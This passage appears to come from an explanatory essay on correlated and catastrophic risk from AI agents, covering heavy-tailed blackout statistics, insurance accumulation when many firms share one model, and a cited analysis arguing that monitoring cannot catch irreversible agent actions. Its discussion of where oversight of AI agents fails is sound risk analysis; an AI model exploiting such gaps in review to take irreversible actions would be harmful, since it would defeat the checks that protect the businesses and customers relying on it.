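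Practice can prevent this. Airlines already send pilots to simulators, and a waterworks could run without AI for a few days each year. Such practice costs money and makes the service slightly worse on those days, so competing companies have a reason to skip it. Different AI systems could also serve as the fallback. That would protect against a fault in one company's model, but perhaps not against unfamiliar conditions that cause errors in all of them.

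### What a record of moderate accidents can prove

A history of many moderate accidents and no catastrophes is stronger evidence that catastrophes don't happen if accidents quickly become rarer as they get larger. People's heights have a thin tail, meaning extreme values are so rare that nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person in a large crowd. If accident sizes have a heavy tail, extreme values are less rare, and the next record accident can be far larger than the last.

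Blackouts seem to have a heavy tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, analysed 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002. Among those that affected at least 230,000 customers, the chance that a blackout affected more than x customers was roughly

(230,000 / x)^1.3

so a blackout ten times as large was about 20 times as rare. With N such blackouts, one of them on average exceeds

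230,000 × N^(1/1.3)

customers. The table compares this with a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution that has the same minimum and the same average, about a million customers.

| Number of large blackouts | Size that one is expected to exceed, heavy tail | Size that one is expected to exceed, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 million customers | 2.0 million |
| 100 | 7.9 million | 3.8 million |
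| 1,000 | 47 million | 5.5 million |
| 10,000 | 270 million | 7.3 million |

The heavy tail gives a figure more than eight times as large as the thin tail's with a thousand blackouts, but a smaller one with ten, so a short record of moderate blackouts would not reveal the danger.

The largest blackout in the data affected 7.5 million customers. In August 2003, the year after the data end, a blackout cut off about 50 million people, or perhaps 20 million customers, since one account often serves a whole household. Under the heavy-tailed formula, about one in 330 large blackouts would be at least that big, compared with about one in 160 billion under the thin-tailed formula.

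The heavy tail cannot continue forever. The United States has only about 160 million electricity customers, so the 270 million in the table is impossible. The country's grid also has three main parts, and a single cascade could not easily spread from one to another. Clauset and colleagues also found that other formulas fitted the data about as well. Blackouts therefore show that the largest accident so far can be a poor guide to the largest one to come, but they do not show that a global catastrophe is possible.

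Even if we assume no particular formula, a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 independent accidents have included no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). At that rate, 10,000 similar accidents caused by AI agents would include about 30 catastrophes. Nobody yet has enough data on serious AI accidents to estimate how likely the most extreme ones are, and both the systems and their uses are changing too fast for old records to be reliable.

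### How insurers treat many losses at once

Insurers face this problem when many customers suffer losses together, and they call it accumulation. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If they all come from a single AI model fault that occurs about once a century, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer has to pay $10 billion in one year.

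*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. It also reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers have not charged for that risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

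In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage reduces economic output by several trillion dollars. Most of that loss comes from a wider slowdown, made worse when insurers suddenly withdraw cover. They compare this withdrawal with the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a lack of terrorism insurance held up construction and grounded aircraft. The figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so the loss would be a severe recession but well short of a global catastrophe.

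Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030. Several of them work for companies that would sell it, so they have an interest in saying this. But they accept that ordinary insurance cannot cover the largest losses, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure. For these they suggest a fund shared by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government support. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider. This leaves customers without cover for the kind of failure most likely to hit all of them together.

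Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, are more pessimistic about what monitoring can do. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how much the agent can affect. For example, a hypothetical agent that controls $10 million and has a one-in-a-million chance per action of losing half of it has an expected loss of $5 per action. If a company's agents take a million such actions a day, its expected loss is $5 million a day.

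When many agents share a model, their errors are correlated, so adding more agents cannot reduce the risk below a certain level. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents without a shared fault may produce a similar effect if they copy one another more when markets are under stress. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. All the numbers in their models are illustrative, and they describe finding realistic ones as an open problem.

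Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result concerns irreversible harm. They prove that detection is useless against it, but only by assuming that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is true if an agent can send money abroad instantly, but not if the bank holds the payment for review. Nagaraj and Lee might count such a hold as prevention rather than detection. Either way, the size of the worst loss depends heavily on which irreversible actions a company lets its agents take without approval.
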